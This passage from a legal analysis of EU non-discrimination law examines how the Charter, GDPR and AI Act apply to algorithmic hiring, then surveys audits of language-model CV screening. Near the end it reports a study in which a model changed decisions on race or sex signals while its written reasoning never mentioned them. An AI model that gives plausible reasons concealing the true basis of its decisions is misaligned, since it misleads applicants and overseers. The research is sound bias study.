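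Still, Jääskinen's objection is mainly about scope, so it is much weaker if some other EU measure, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, already governs the dispute. Reading "such as" literally would not then extend the EU's powers into a new field. This was the situation in *K.L. v X*, where the directive on fixed-term work governed the dispute and the Polish court asked whether Article 21 also protected a worker against less favourable treatment because of a fixed-term contract.

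Pitruzzella (2023), in *Opinion of Advocate General Pitruzzella delivered on 30 March 2023*, advised the Court that Article 21 does not cover discrimination based on a worker's type of contract. He agreed that the article's list of grounds is not exhaustive and noted that the drafters had deliberately left it open. But in his view the named grounds also show what kind of ground the drafters had in mind. He argued that they all concern human dignity, so an unnamed ground qualifies only if it does too. He considered the type of contract a socio-economic matter that falls outside the article. He contrasted the article with open clauses such as "good faith", whose meaning judges can adapt as society changes, and pointed out that Directive 2000/78 does not cover discrimination by professional category.

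This line is hard to draw because the list itself includes property and social origin, which look socio-economic, yet Pitruzzella counts both among the grounds related to dignity. He could perhaps answer that poverty affects a person in every setting, whereas a contract type is a position within one job, but he does not develop the point in the opinion.

Pitruzzella's use of the European Convention on Human Rights is also open to question. Article 14 prohibits discrimination on listed grounds or "other status". He read the case law as adding only grounds connected with dignity, such as gender identity and disability, but the European Court of Human Rights has often required little more than a personal characteristic that distinguishes people or groups from one another. Where Charter and Convention rights correspond, the Charter sets the Convention's level of protection as a minimum and allows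 EU law to go further, so the Court of Justice need not copy that approach.

Pitruzzella also wrote that the Court had repeatedly ruled out any power to expand the list in Article 21. The Court did not decide that in *Chacón Navas* or *Kaltoft*. In both cases it refused to expand the list in Directive 2000/78, and in *Kaltoft* it found the Charter inapplicable, so it did not need to interpret "such as" in Article 21.

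The judgment in *K.L. v X* did not settle the matter either, because the Court did not answer the question about Article 21 or explain why. Article 47 is the only Charter article in the official keywords, which FRA's *CJEU Case C-715/20 / Judgment* (2024) reproduces. The dignity reading therefore remains one adviser's opinion, which the Court has neither adopted nor rejected. But the case involved an unlisted ground in a dispute that EU law clearly governed, and the judges chose not to use Article 21. This is some evidence that they are reluctant to recognise grounds that the article does not list.

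### Article 20 and differences of any kind

Article 20 contains no list, so a claimant who relies on it does not have to show that a characteristic resembles sex or religion. In *Chatzi* (2010), a mother of twins in Greece asked for two periods of parental leave. She complained that the law treated different situations alike, although no list of prohibited grounds includes having twins. Eurac Research's *The 20th of all EU-r rights* reports that the EU directive on parental leave did not itself give her a second period, but the principle of equal treatment obliged national lawmakers to take account of the position of parents of twins.

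*Milkova* concerned a Bulgarian law that gave disabled employees extra protection against dismissal but gave disabled civil servants none. Both groups were disabled, so the difference depended on the type of job, which is an unlisted ground. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) nevertheless applied the general principle, because Bulgaria had introduced the protection under an option in Directive 2000/78. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the two groups were comparable. If they were, and nothing justified the difference, the civil servants had to receive the same protection.

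*Milkova* is the best authority for the view that the principle reaches beyond listed grounds. It is consistent with *Kaltoft* because a specific EU provision already applied to the Bulgarian rule in *Milkova*, while Mr Kaltoft could point to none that applied to his dismissal. But Ms Chatzi and Ms Milkova both challenged choices by a state, and neither case shows that a private company owes anyone equal treatment beyond the listed grounds.

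Pitruzzella argued that Article 20 should never bind private parties. Unlike Article 27, it does not refer to national laws and practices, but he thought it too open to tell one private party what it owes another. If someone complains that the law treats different people alike, as in *Chatzi*, the article does not specify how to treat them instead, so a legislature has to choose. If the complaint is that the law treats comparable people differently, a judge must first decide what makes them comparable, which depends on value judgments. Pitruzzella quoted an earlier Advocate General, Eleanor Sharpston, who wrote that such criteria vary with "the fundamental moral outlook of a given person or society". He also argued that if any unjustified difference were enough for a claim against a private party, Article 21 would be unnecessary.

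The argument from vagueness is not conclusive, because judges in private disputes regularly apply open standards. In equal pay cases, for example, they decide whether two quite different jobs are of equal value. The long list of grounds in Article 21 is harder to explain if Article 20 already bound every employer on all grounds. A defender of that reading could reply that Article 21 still matters because it leaves less room to justify unequal treatment, but the case law gives this reply little support.

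### Which reasons can excuse unequal treatment

Article 52(1) of the Charter allows limits on Charter rights if a law provides for them and they respect the essence of the right. The limits must also be necessary and proportionate, and must either serve a general interest that the EU recognises or protect the rights of others. The same test applies to direct and indirect discrimination. The Charter has no equivalent of the directives' short list of exceptions for direct discrimination.

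*Glatzel* shows how much discretion the legislature has. The German authorities refused Wolfgang Glatzel a licence for lorries of between 3.5 and 7.5 tonnes because he could see only hand movements with his right eye. His vision was perfect in his left eye and with both eyes open. An EU directive required a minimum acuity of 0.1 in the weaker eye, which a Bavarian court thought excessive after hearing medical experts. The Court of Justice was willing to assume that he was disabled, but it upheld the rule for the sake of road safety. On complex medical questions it would intervene only if the legislature had made a manifest error, and the legislature had followed a group of experts who wanted lorry drivers to have a "spare eye", though they acknowledged a shortage of research.

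Mr Glatzel also relied on Article 20. Drivers of light vehicles who failed the eye test could ask for an individual medical examination, but he could not. The Court decided that the two groups of drivers were not in comparable situations, so the difference needed no justification and that part of his claim failed.

The exclusion in *Léger* (2015) concerned sexual orientation more obviously, since French rules permanently barred any man who had had sex with a man from giving blood. Directive 2000/78 applies only to work, so the Court asked whether the ban was a necessary and proportionate way to protect patients' health, and left the French court to decide. An employer that permanently barred gay men from a job for a comparable reason would have to meet the far stricter test of an occupational requirement.

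The directives cover a few characteristics in a few fields, and there the legislature decided that almost nothing should excuse direct discrimination. The Charter and the general principle apply to everything the EU legislates on, and nearly every law treats some people differently from others. Prohibiting differences on every conceivable ground, with only narrow exceptions, would make most laws unlawful, so an open list of grounds requires a looser test for justifying a difference in treatment.

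A wider principle would therefore give Ana a weaker right than the ban on direct sex discrimination. If marking down a career gap were direct sex discrimination, the company could not defend it by saying that it values recent experience. If the gap counted only as an unlisted ground under the general principle, the company could use that defence and argue that a loss of 5 points was proportionate. Claimants who rely on Article 21 for a listed ground keep the stricter rule. In *Egenberger* the Court told national judges to take account of the balance the legislature had struck in Directive 2000/78.

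It is also unclear how Article 52(1) would work against a private company. It requires any limit on a Charter right to be "provided for by law", and no law told the company to score typing speed. On a literal reading, the company could never justify its criterion, and neither could an employer that prefers applicants with better references. A court would more likely fall back on the test in *Glatzel*, under which a difference in treatment must rest on an objective and reasonable criterion, be connected with a legitimate aim, and be proportionate. The court would also have to weigh the company's freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the Charter protects.

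### Five features of a job application

The table applies these readings to the three features in Ana's case and to two others that a screening tool could pick up from a CV.

| Feature | Do the directives name it? | Does Article 21 name it? | Does it fit the dignity reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap | No | No | Probably not |
| Postcode | No | No | Probably not |
| Poverty | No | Perhaps, as "property" or "social origin" | Arguably |
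| Language | No | Yes | Yes |
| Typing rhythm | No | No | No |

Language is the only clear case of a ground that Article 21 names and the directives omit. *The Court of Justice and Equal Treatment* (2020), a booklet by the Court of Justice of the European Union on its case law, describes a 2012 ruling on recruitment to the EU civil service. The Court held that the EU had discriminated on grounds of language by publishing competition notices only in German, English and French and requiring candidates to take selection tests in one of those languages.

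The employer there was the EU itself. The language cases closest to private hiring are *Groener* (1989) and *Angonese*, both on free movement of workers. They allow an employer to require a language if the job calls for it, but not to insist that applicants learned it in the employer's country or hold a certificate from there. A tool that gave points only for local certificates could be challenged under Article 45 TFEU. A tool that marked down slightly foreign phrasing in a CV might breach the ban on ethnic discrimination. If neither rule applied, the applicant could rely only on Article 21 of the Charter, and would have to find an EU rule that brought the dispute within its scope.

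Whether the principle covers poverty is less certain. "Property" in Article 21 could well protect people who have none, and "social origin" could protect people from poor families. But an applicant who is poor today need not come from a poor family, and Pitruzzella's exclusion of socio-economic grounds weighs against protection. For now, an applicant who loses points for being poor is in much the same position as the Dutch customers in the Dazure case, who paid more for life insurance because they lived in poor neighbourhoods.

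The claim open to an applicant with a career gap depends largely on the reason for the gap. If the applicant took six months off after an operation, *Chacón Navas*, which had similar facts, would defeat a claim based on sickness. An applicant whose gap reflects a lasting impairment can plead disability, and one who spent years raising children can claim sex discrimination. Where someone lives resembles none of the listed grounds, but a postcode may similarly stand in for ethnic origin. In all these situations, the applicant does better to link the feature to a listed ground than to ask a court to recognise a new one.

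A claim based on typing rhythm would be weakest under the dignity reading, since hardly anyone faces contempt for the way they type. It would be stronger under the European Court of Human Rights' broader test, because security software already uses typing rhythm to tell people apart, and strongest under Article 20. Companies can usually give some reason for considering recent experience or even the length of a commute. But Ana's company cannot interpret its combination of browser and typing data, so it would struggle to name an objective criterion and the aim it relates to. It might find a statistical link between the data and good job performance, and a court would have to decide whether a correlation that nobody can explain is reason enough. As the law stands, the company would probably not have to justify using the data under Article 20, because no ruling applies that article to private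 parties.

### Longer lists in national law

National statutes may serve an applicant better, because they bind private employers independently of the general principle. In France, Article L1132-1 of the Labour Code lists place of residence, physical appearance and economic vulnerability, and it applies to recruitment. An applicant in France could therefore challenge the use of her postcode without first proving that it is a proxy for another ground.

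When Mr Kaltoft lost his job, the Danish act against discrimination in the labour market covered skin colour, political affiliation and social origin in addition to the EU grounds. It expressly protected applicants as well as employees. But it did not mention weight and had no clause covering other characteristics, so his union turned to EU law.

The Polish Labour Code, by contrast, requires equal treatment in hiring, employment conditions and dismissal, and in the 2020 text that Pitruzzella quotes, it introduces its list of protected grounds with "in particular". The listed grounds include political beliefs, trade union membership and having a fixed-term contract. The words "in particular" leave the list open, much as "such as" does in Article 21, but they appear in a statute that binds employers. A Polish applicant could at least argue that the code forbids selection by typing rhythm, without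 having to show that EU law governs the dispute.

An open clause does not guarantee success, however. When Eurest dismissed Ms Chacón Navas, the Spanish constitution already prohibited discrimination on grounds of "any other condition or personal or social circumstance". Spanish courts still tended to treat dismissals for sickness as unlawful but not void, because the law did not expressly name sickness as a ground between private individuals. Parliament later passed Law 15/2022, which names illness and socio-economic situation and keeps an open clause. Judges who apply such a clause to typing data will have to decide how closely an unnamed ground must resemble the named ones, which is much the same question that Pitruzzella faced. Where the national list is closed and omits the feature, an applicant who cannot link it to a listed ground must first find an EU rule that governs the dispute,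 which Mr Kaltoft failed to do.

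## Whether hiring software brings the case within EU law

An applicant rejected by software may be better placed than Mr Kaltoft, because two EU regulations deal with such software and bind private companies directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies use applicants' personal data, and the AI Act has special rules for artificial intelligence systems used in recruitment. If either regulation brings the rejection within the scope of EU law, the applicant can at least ask a court to apply the open list in Article 21 of the Charter.

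Ana needs this argument only for the typing pattern, and for the postcode unless it stands in for a listed ground such as ethnic origin. The directive on sex discrimination already covers her complaint about the career gap.

### When a Member State implements EU law

Under Article 51(1) of the Charter, the Charter binds Member States only when they implement EU law. In *Åkerberg Fransson* (2013), the Court of Justice read this to cover more than statutes passed to carry out a directive. The Swedish tax authority had made Hans Åkerberg Fransson, a self-employed fisherman, pay surcharges for incorrect tax returns, and a prosecutor then charged him over the same returns. He relied on Article 50 of the Charter, which forbids punishing someone twice for one offence. The Court held that the Charter applied because EU law obliges Member States to collect value added tax (VAT) and to fight fraud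 against the EU budget, even though Sweden had not passed its penalty rules to implement EU law and only part of the case concerned VAT. It stated that "the applicability of European Union law entails applicability of the fundamental rights" (quoted in Fontanelli's 2025 teaching material on the Charter).

The Court was stricter in *Siragusa v Regione Sicilia* (2014). Cruciano Siragusa had altered his property in a protected Sicilian landscape without permission, and the authorities ordered him to restore it. He invoked the Charter's right to property. EU environmental law touches on landscapes, but it does not oblige Italy to protect them in the way the Italian statute did. The Court held that it had no jurisdiction, and that it is not enough for two fields to be closely related or for one to affect the other indirectly. According to Judging the Charter, the points a court checks include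 whether the national law is meant to implement EU law, what kind of law it is, whether it has objectives other than those covered by EU law, and whether specific EU rules exist on the matter or can affect it. *Siragusa and the eternal recurrence*, a commentary from Diritti Comparati, points out that the Court could have applied the *Åkerberg Fransson* formula and chose not to.

Since *TSN and AKT* (2019), a case about Finnish holiday rules, the Court has often, though not always, added that EU law must impose a specific obligation in the area concerned. Its Advocates General have often disagreed with it about which cases fall within EU law.

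All these tests assume a challenge to a national law. The typing pattern involves only a company's choice, so most of the *Siragusa* questions do not apply. In *Egenberger* the Court used a looser phrase for disputes between private parties, "a field covered by EU law", and did not say how closely the EU rule must cover the matter in dispute.

### The argument from data protection

Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, gives the fullest argument that hiring software brings a case within EU law. A tool that screens CVs processes personal data, so the GDPR applies. A Member State that applies an EU regulation acts within the scope of EU law, so the Charter applies too, including Article 21, which the Court has already enforced against private employers. On this argument, a screening tool must not discriminate on any ground that Article 21 names,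 or on a related one. Parviainen's examples are language and genetic features, which the directives leave out.

She also expects that the more grounds the law protects, the more likely it is that a feature the tool uses as a proxy is itself a protected ground or is inextricably linked to one.

Parviainen acknowledges that a longer list of protected grounds helps only if somebody can detect the proxy and understand it. She notes that the Charter allows more justifications than the directives do, and that applicants in Member States with long national lists would gain little. She also finds the effect of Article 20 between private parties unclear. That uncertainty matters for Ana because Article 21 would probably cover only her postcode, and then only as a sign of poverty or social origin.

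### Governing the data and governing the choice

The GDPR applies to almost any use of a computer to handle information about a person. An employer who receives CVs by e-mail is covered, whether or not an algorithm ranks them. If that were enough to bring a case within EU law, Article 21 of the Charter would prohibit nearly every employer, landlord and shop in the EU from discriminating on an open list of grounds. The municipality that dismissed Mr Kaltoft presumably kept its staff records on a computer, and an EU data protection directive was in force at the time, but the Court found nothing to connect his dismissal with EU law.

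The closest precedent is *Coca-Cola European Partners Deutschland* (2022), in which workers relied on Article 20 of the Charter to challenge a collective agreement that paid a higher supplement for irregular night work than for regular night work. The Court held that the agreement did not implement EU law, because the Working Time Directive regulates night work to protect health but does not regulate pay for it. An employer can make the same distinction about the GDPR, which regulates how a company handles applicants' data but contains no rule about whom it should hire.

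A reasonable reply is that pay is separate from working hours, but scoring an applicant is itself data processing. The GDPR calls it profiling, which it defines to include the automated evaluation of a person's performance at work. When the tool takes points off for a postcode, the processing and the unequal treatment are the same event. When a recruiter reads a CV on a screen and dislikes the address, the objectionable step takes place in the recruiter's head. On this argument, the Charter would apply to the scoring but not to every decision made with the help of a computer. This is narrower than what Parviainen proposes, and easier to defend.

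*K.L. v X* gives the reply some support, because the directive in that case served only to trigger a Charter right that it does not spell out. *Åkerberg Fransson* is similar, since the EU rules on VAT do not deal with double punishment. So the GDPR need not contain an equality rule to serve as the trigger.

But in both cases EU law imposed a duty that bore on the act being challenged. The missing reasons that put the Polish dismissal rule in breach of the directive also made it hard to go to court. The Swedish penalties enforced a duty to collect VAT. Ana would have to show a comparable GDPR duty that bears on the company's decision to mark her down. Even then, the GDPR would give a judge little help in deciding which differences between applicants are unlawful.

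### National extras and the EU's powers

*Julián Hernández* (2014) is often cited against arguments of this kind. When lawsuits over unfair dismissal dragged on, Spain covered part of the workers' back pay, and paid them directly if the employer was insolvent. It did not do this for void dismissals. According to Judging the Charter's *Hernandez and others*, the claimants had won a ruling that their dismissals were void and then found that their employer was insolvent. They relied on Article 20 of the Charter. An EU directive guarantees a minimum to employees of insolvent firms and leaves states free to do more. The Court held that a state that chooses to do more is not implementing EU law, so the Charter did not apply.

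The ruling matters most to applicants who sue under a national list of protected grounds that is longer than the EU's. France chose to add place of residence, so an applicant there who relies on that ground alone cannot use the Charter to strengthen her claim. The ruling has less force against the GDPR argument, because the GDPR applies directly to the company that scores applicants, rather than setting minimum rules on hiring that a state has chosen to exceed.

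Article 51(2) is a more serious obstacle. It forbids using the Charter to extend the field of EU law beyond the EU's powers. The official Explanations, reproduced by Judging the Charter, trace this rule to *Grant* (1998). A British train company gave travel concessions to its employees' partners, but refused them to Lisa Grant because her partner was a woman. The Court declined to extend the rules on sex discrimination to her case, and said that fundamental rights could not widen the Treaty's scope. The legislature provided protection two years later, in Directive 2000/78. The guide to the Charter on the European e-Justice Portal likewise warns that the EU's power to combat a type of discrimination does not make the Charter apply in a field that the equality directives don't cover.

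Parviainen can answer that she relies on a regulation in force, not on a power to legislate. But new EU bans on discrimination need a unanimous Council, whereas the EU adopted the GDPR by majority vote, to protect personal data. If the GDPR made Article 21 apply to every dispute involving a computer, a data protection law would have done what governments have failed to agree on since 2008, and on more grounds of discrimination. The Court would probably see that as the extension that Article 51(2) rules out.

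The Court also showed little interest in the idea when it had the chance. Parviainen concedes that the judges did not turn to the Charter in *Jyske Finans* (2017), a case about a car lender's identity checks, although an EU directive on money laundering was also involved. Not mentioning the Charter is weaker evidence than refusing to apply it, since the Court mostly answers the questions that national courts send it.

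### What Ana's employer would be breaching

The argument can be tested on Ana's case by asking which duties in the GDPR the company has probably broken.

| GDPR provision | Duty | Breach in Ana's case? | About equal treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(c) | Use only data that are relevant and necessary for the purpose | Probably, for the browser and typing data; hardly for the career gap | No |
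| Article 9 | Do not process sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, without a special justification | Only if the tool infers such facts, for example from the postcode | Indirectly |
| Article 22 | Take no decision with serious effects by automated means alone, subject to exceptions | Probably, if nobody looked at her application; the company may answer that it had 1,000 to handle | No |
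| Article 5(1)(a) | Process data lawfully, fairly and transparently | Arguable | Perhaps |

The company will find its use of browser and typing data hardest to defend. It cannot explain what the data show about an applicant, so it will struggle to prove that it needs them. But the breach would be the same if it had collected the data from everyone and given every applicant full marks. Whether Article 22 applies doesn't depend on the outcome either. It covers unbiased software that rejects people without human involvement, but not a biased ranking if a recruiter really makes the decision.

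Article 9 comes closer, because its list resembles a list of protected grounds. The list includes political opinions and trade union membership, which the equality directives do not name, and omits sex and age. But Article 9 restricts use of the listed information even when that use would favour the person concerned.

The remaining possible basis is the word "fairly" in Article 5 of the GDPR. Under the GDPR's preamble, companies that profile people should prevent discriminatory effects based on ethnic origin, political opinion, religion, trade union membership, genetic or health status, or sexual orientation. The preamble creates no duties, and its examples don't include postcodes or typing patterns. But in its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national data protection authorities, treats non-discrimination as one element of fairness.

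Ana could use this to make a more modest claim. Courts must interpret EU legislation in line with the Charter, so she could ask a judge to read "fairly" in the GDPR in the light of Article 21. She would then be alleging a breach of the GDPR, which binds the company directly, and would not have to show that the Charter itself has horizontal effect. She would also avoid much of the dispute over scope, because nobody doubts that the GDPR governs the scoring. The judge would still have to decide which differences are unfair, and the reading is untested. Even so, this looks like a better use of the GDPR than arguing that it makes the whole Charter apply.

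### The AI Act and its postponed rules

The AI Act is a more natural basis for bringing hiring software within EU law because it expressly covers recruitment. Annex III lists systems intended for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, in particular those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. A listed system can avoid that classification if it does only minor or preparatory tasks, but not if it profiles people, as Ana's tool does. Some simple tools, perhaps including a recruiter's hand-made points table, may fall outside the Act altogether, because its definition of an AI system is not meant to cover rules written only by humans. The GDPR would still apply to such a table.

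Parviainen suggested in 2024 that the AI Act might bring complex hiring systems within EU law. At that time, the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| AI Act rules | Status in December 2026 | Effect on a company like Ana's |
|---|---|---|
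| Banned practices (Article 5) | In force since February 2025 | Relevant only if the tool does something banned, such as inferring emotions in the workplace |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | In force, in a weaker form since July 2026 | Must take measures to support staff's understanding of AI, with no set level to reach |
| Sensitive data for bias checks (Article 4a) | In force since July 2026 | May use such data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions |
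| Transparency (Article 50) | In force since 2 August 2026 | Applies to a chatbot that interviews applicants, for example, but not to silent ranking |
| High-risk classification, requirements for systems, and duties of vendors and employers (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | None yet |

COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note, stresses that the postponement did not affect the transparency duties. But it covers everything in the Act that is specific to recruitment tools, including their classification as high-risk. The later date of 2 August 2028 applies to AI in regulated products, not hiring. The right to an explanation of individual decisions is outside the postponed sections, but it depends on a system being high-risk, so it is uncertain whether the right currently applies.

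None of the rules now in force gives an applicant like Ana a right to equal treatment. Article 4a comes nearest, but it only permits employers to look for bias, and the regulation states expressly that they have no obligation under it to do so. The company could therefore lawfully decide not to test whether its postcode feature disadvantages an ethnic minority.

A duty that does not yet apply is also a weak basis for bringing a case within EU law. An employer sued over a rejection in 2026 could compare the high-risk rules with the directive in *Bartsch*, whose transposition deadline had not yet passed. Ana could reply that the Act is already in force and only some of its duties do not yet apply. But that is unlikely to be enough, since the Court now tends to look for a specific obligation.

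The argument that hiring software brings the case within EU law will be stronger from December 2027. EU law will then require vendors to examine their training data for bias, and employers to assign people to oversee the system and to tell applicants that they are using it. These duties concern the selection of applicants itself, and the EU imposed them partly to prevent discrimination, so it will be harder to argue that EU law governs only the data.

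Yet the Act does not define discrimination. Its duty to check for bias refers to "discrimination prohibited under Union law", so the directives and the Charter determine what is prohibited. An applicant's argument would be circular if it relied on the Act to make Article 21 applicable and on Article 21 to show what the Act prohibits. The Act's wording fits better with the view that the legislature kept the existing grounds and added ways of enforcing them.

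Some tools may never come under the high-risk rules. If a vendor put a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the rules will apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The cutoff applies to the date the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a private company could buy an unchanged copy in 2029 and still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Vendors of ranking software often retrain their models, and courts will probably have to decide how much retraining amounts to a significant change in design.

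## How screening tools come to use proxies, and what audits have found

The AI Act will not require vendors to check their training data for bias before December 2027, so most of what outsiders know about hiring tools comes from researchers. They have explained how a tool that never receives an applicant's sex or ethnicity can still disadvantage women or minorities. Since 2025, several teams have run large tests on the language models that employers can now use to read CVs, with conflicting results.

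### How a deleted characteristic comes back

A learning algorithm needs examples with an answer attached, called a label. For a hiring tool, the label is usually something the employer already has on file, such as who got an interview, what rating a manager gave or how long someone stayed. These records reflect other people's decisions. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that stereotypes about competence lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees. An algorithm trained to reproduce such ratings cannot separate that prejudice from good judgment.

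Take Ana's company again, and suppose its recruiters used to give marks that followed this formula, where "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man:

mark = 61 + 2 × years of experience − 13 × woman

An algorithm trained on these marks would find the 13-point penalty and copy it, so the vendor deletes sex from the data and trains the model again. Assume that the earlier applicants had the same mix of sexes and career gaps as the 1,000 in Ana's round, and that experience had nothing to do with either. Two thirds of the people with a gap were women (200 of 300), against two sevenths of those without one (200 of 700). The marks of people with a gap were therefore lower on average by 13 × (2/3 − 2/7), or about 5 points, although no recruiter ever paid attention to the gap. The best formula the algorithm can now find is roughly:

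score = 57 + 2 × years of experience − 5 × gap

| Applicant with seven years' experience | Score with sex as an input | Score after deleting sex |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with a gap | 62 | 66 |
| Woman without a gap | 62 | 71 |
| Man with a gap | 75 | 66 |
| Man without a gap | 75 | 71 |

Deleting sex as a feature cuts the average difference between men and women from 13 points to less than 2. But a woman with a gap, such as Ana, still misses the cut-off of 70, and a man with a gap now loses points because of a prejudice against women. Each further feature correlated with sex, such as part-time work or degree subject, lets the algorithm restore more of the old penalty. A set of features that identified sex perfectly would bring back all 13 points.

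Nobody can tell from the weight of −5 alone whether it came from bias against women. Recruiters with no such bias, who disliked gaps in any applicant's history, could have produced the same formula. To find out, someone would need the old marks and the applicants' sex, and the vendor may have deleted the data on sex to be fair.

Fabris and colleagues describe several other features that can act as proxies, as the gap does. Work history reflects the division of occupations between men and women. Commuting distance can stand in for ethnic origin where discrimination has shaped who lives in which neighbourhood, and voice pitch in a video interview can stand in for sex. Hiring decisions also affect the data used to train later versions of the tool. An applicant whom the tool rejects never gets the chance to earn a good appraisal, so the next version has no appraisal of her to learn from.

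In the best-known example, the press reported in 2018 that Amazon had given up an experimental CV-screening tool trained on records of mostly male hires. The tool marked down CVs that mentioned all-women's colleges (Capasso, Arora and colleagues, 2025, *On the Right to Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). Amazon never launched it on the market, according to Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga (2024) in *Fairness, AI & recruitment*. The case illustrates well how a screening tool can come to use proxies, but it is not evidence about the tools that employers use today.

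### Language models that read the whole CV

A language model that rates whole CVs has no list of weights to look up and no column for sex to delete, since a name, a hobby or the choice of words may indicate the applicant's sex. The model can be biased even if the employer's own records are not, because it learned its associations from a vast body of text before the employer started using it.

The wording around the CV also affects the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Women received lower scores when the job advertisement used "agentic" language, the vocabulary of leadership and achievement. "Communal" language, which stresses warmth and care, partly reversed the penalty. The main cause, however, was an explicit label naming the candidate's group. An employer can leave out such a label, so the study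 is less relevant to proxies than its title might suggest.

Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examines 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signal of race or sex changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An applicant who received that reasoning would read a plausible account of her experience and skills, with no hint that a signal of race or sex had changed the decision.

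Answers can also vary from one run to the next, because a language model normally picks each word partly by chance. Researchers usually set this randomness to zero to make results repeatable, but employers may not. Changing the model makes a bigger difference. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models judging the same CVs disagreed on the final verdict for 39% of them. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that models are worse at picking the better candidate when two CVs are similar. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 96% of pairs with different qualifications, but other models did less well. Irrelevant details presumably have the most influence when candidates are close, which in practice often means around the cut-off.

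### Audits that change the name

For decades economists have tested employers for discrimination by sending out identical applications under different names, and researchers now do the same with language models. In the largest recent test, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 6,000 real American job advertisements and fictitious candidates whose profiles matched in everything but the name. Each model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview, for 24,024 pairs of candidates with Black and White names. Thirteen of the models also did so for 48,048 pairs of male and female candidates.

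The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. A field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American firms found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names. No later model significantly favoured White names or men. Most of them favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and women, by up to 5.80. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the models' bias and then brought them closer to neutral. This fits the results for the OpenAI models but remains a hypothesis.

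Karvonen and Marks had found bias in the same direction a year earlier, in a study that also tested whether instructions against bias work. In a bare test, the instructions nearly eliminated the gaps. But when the researchers added a company's name, location and published description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared in favour of Black and female candidates, despite the instructions. In one setting, asking the models to reason before answering removed the bias, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The bias persisted after the researchers cut the diversity language from the company's description, so that language was not the cause.

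These results suggest that a language model will not necessarily mark women down because of their sex. A bias in favour of women would still be unequal treatment, and EU law also protects men against sex discrimination.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they had five models estimate salaries instead. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The versions differed in more than the name, since women's CVs contained words such as "empathetic" and men's contained words such as "decisive", as CVs and references often do.

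When the researchers separated the two effects on 300 CVs, masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role they tested, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

DeepSeek and Llama models favoured women in the yes-or-no test and men in the salary test, although the two teams may have used different versions. A vendor that tests only whom a model would invite could therefore miss bias in the salaries the model suggests, and vice versa.

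### Whether removing the name helps

Removing names from CVs helps when the name is the only clue to gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, using 12 pairs of names. The models favoured women, and telling them to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. The filter that removed personal details also caused GPT-4o to refuse to answer 42% of the time.

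Real CVs contain clues to ethnicity and sex besides names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore, then added a few lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest one of four ethnic groups and one of two sexes. These additions left the qualifications unchanged and produced 4,000 variants, which the researchers tested on 18 models. The models almost always identified the candidate's ethnicity and sex, inferring ethnicity mainly from languages and sex from activities and hobbies.

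Outcomes also differed, with an average gap of six to seven percentage points between the best- and worst-treated groups, whether a model compared two candidates or scored each separately. Chinese men did best overall, and Malay and Indian women tended to come last. Tan and colleagues concede that membership in a robotics club may indicate ability as well as sex, so they also ran a comparison in which only the stated languages differed, for jobs that required none of them. The Chinese version won most often in all four models tested. Asking for a short explanation widened the gaps slightly on average but narrowed them for some models.

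German job titles often indicate a person's sex, which English ones mostly do not. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write CVs from 30 real job-seeker profiles, each under 40 German and Turkish names. They then deleted the names, made the gendered job titles neutral and trained a simple program to predict the sex of the original name. Given one CV written under a male name and one under a female name, the program could tell which was which about 90% of the time for ChatGPT's CVs and 92% for Gemini's. The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a skilled worker, which both models used more often for women. For men, ChatGPT more often used *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, which the researchers had merged into one form, and Gemini more often used *Profi*. The CVs contained almost no sign of whether the original name was German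 or Turkish.

An applicant who asks a chatbot to polish her CV could therefore add a proxy for her sex without knowing it. But no hiring tool scored these CVs, and a tool that can detect an applicant's sex would not necessarily use it in scoring.

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether a tool infers a protected characteristic and acts on it. Yu and colleagues built 60,884 CVs from American population statistics, so that education, experience, names and places of residence were combined as they are in the real population. They split the difference in scores between groups into a part that runs through qualifications, a part that runs through names and addresses, and a remainder. The remainder was significant in 49 of 80 tests on CVs that did not state sex or race, and they conclude that the models inferred the characteristic and used it. Since a model can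 only react to the contents of the CV, the remainder must also come from some detail in it, perhaps one that the study's categories for names and places were too broad to capture.

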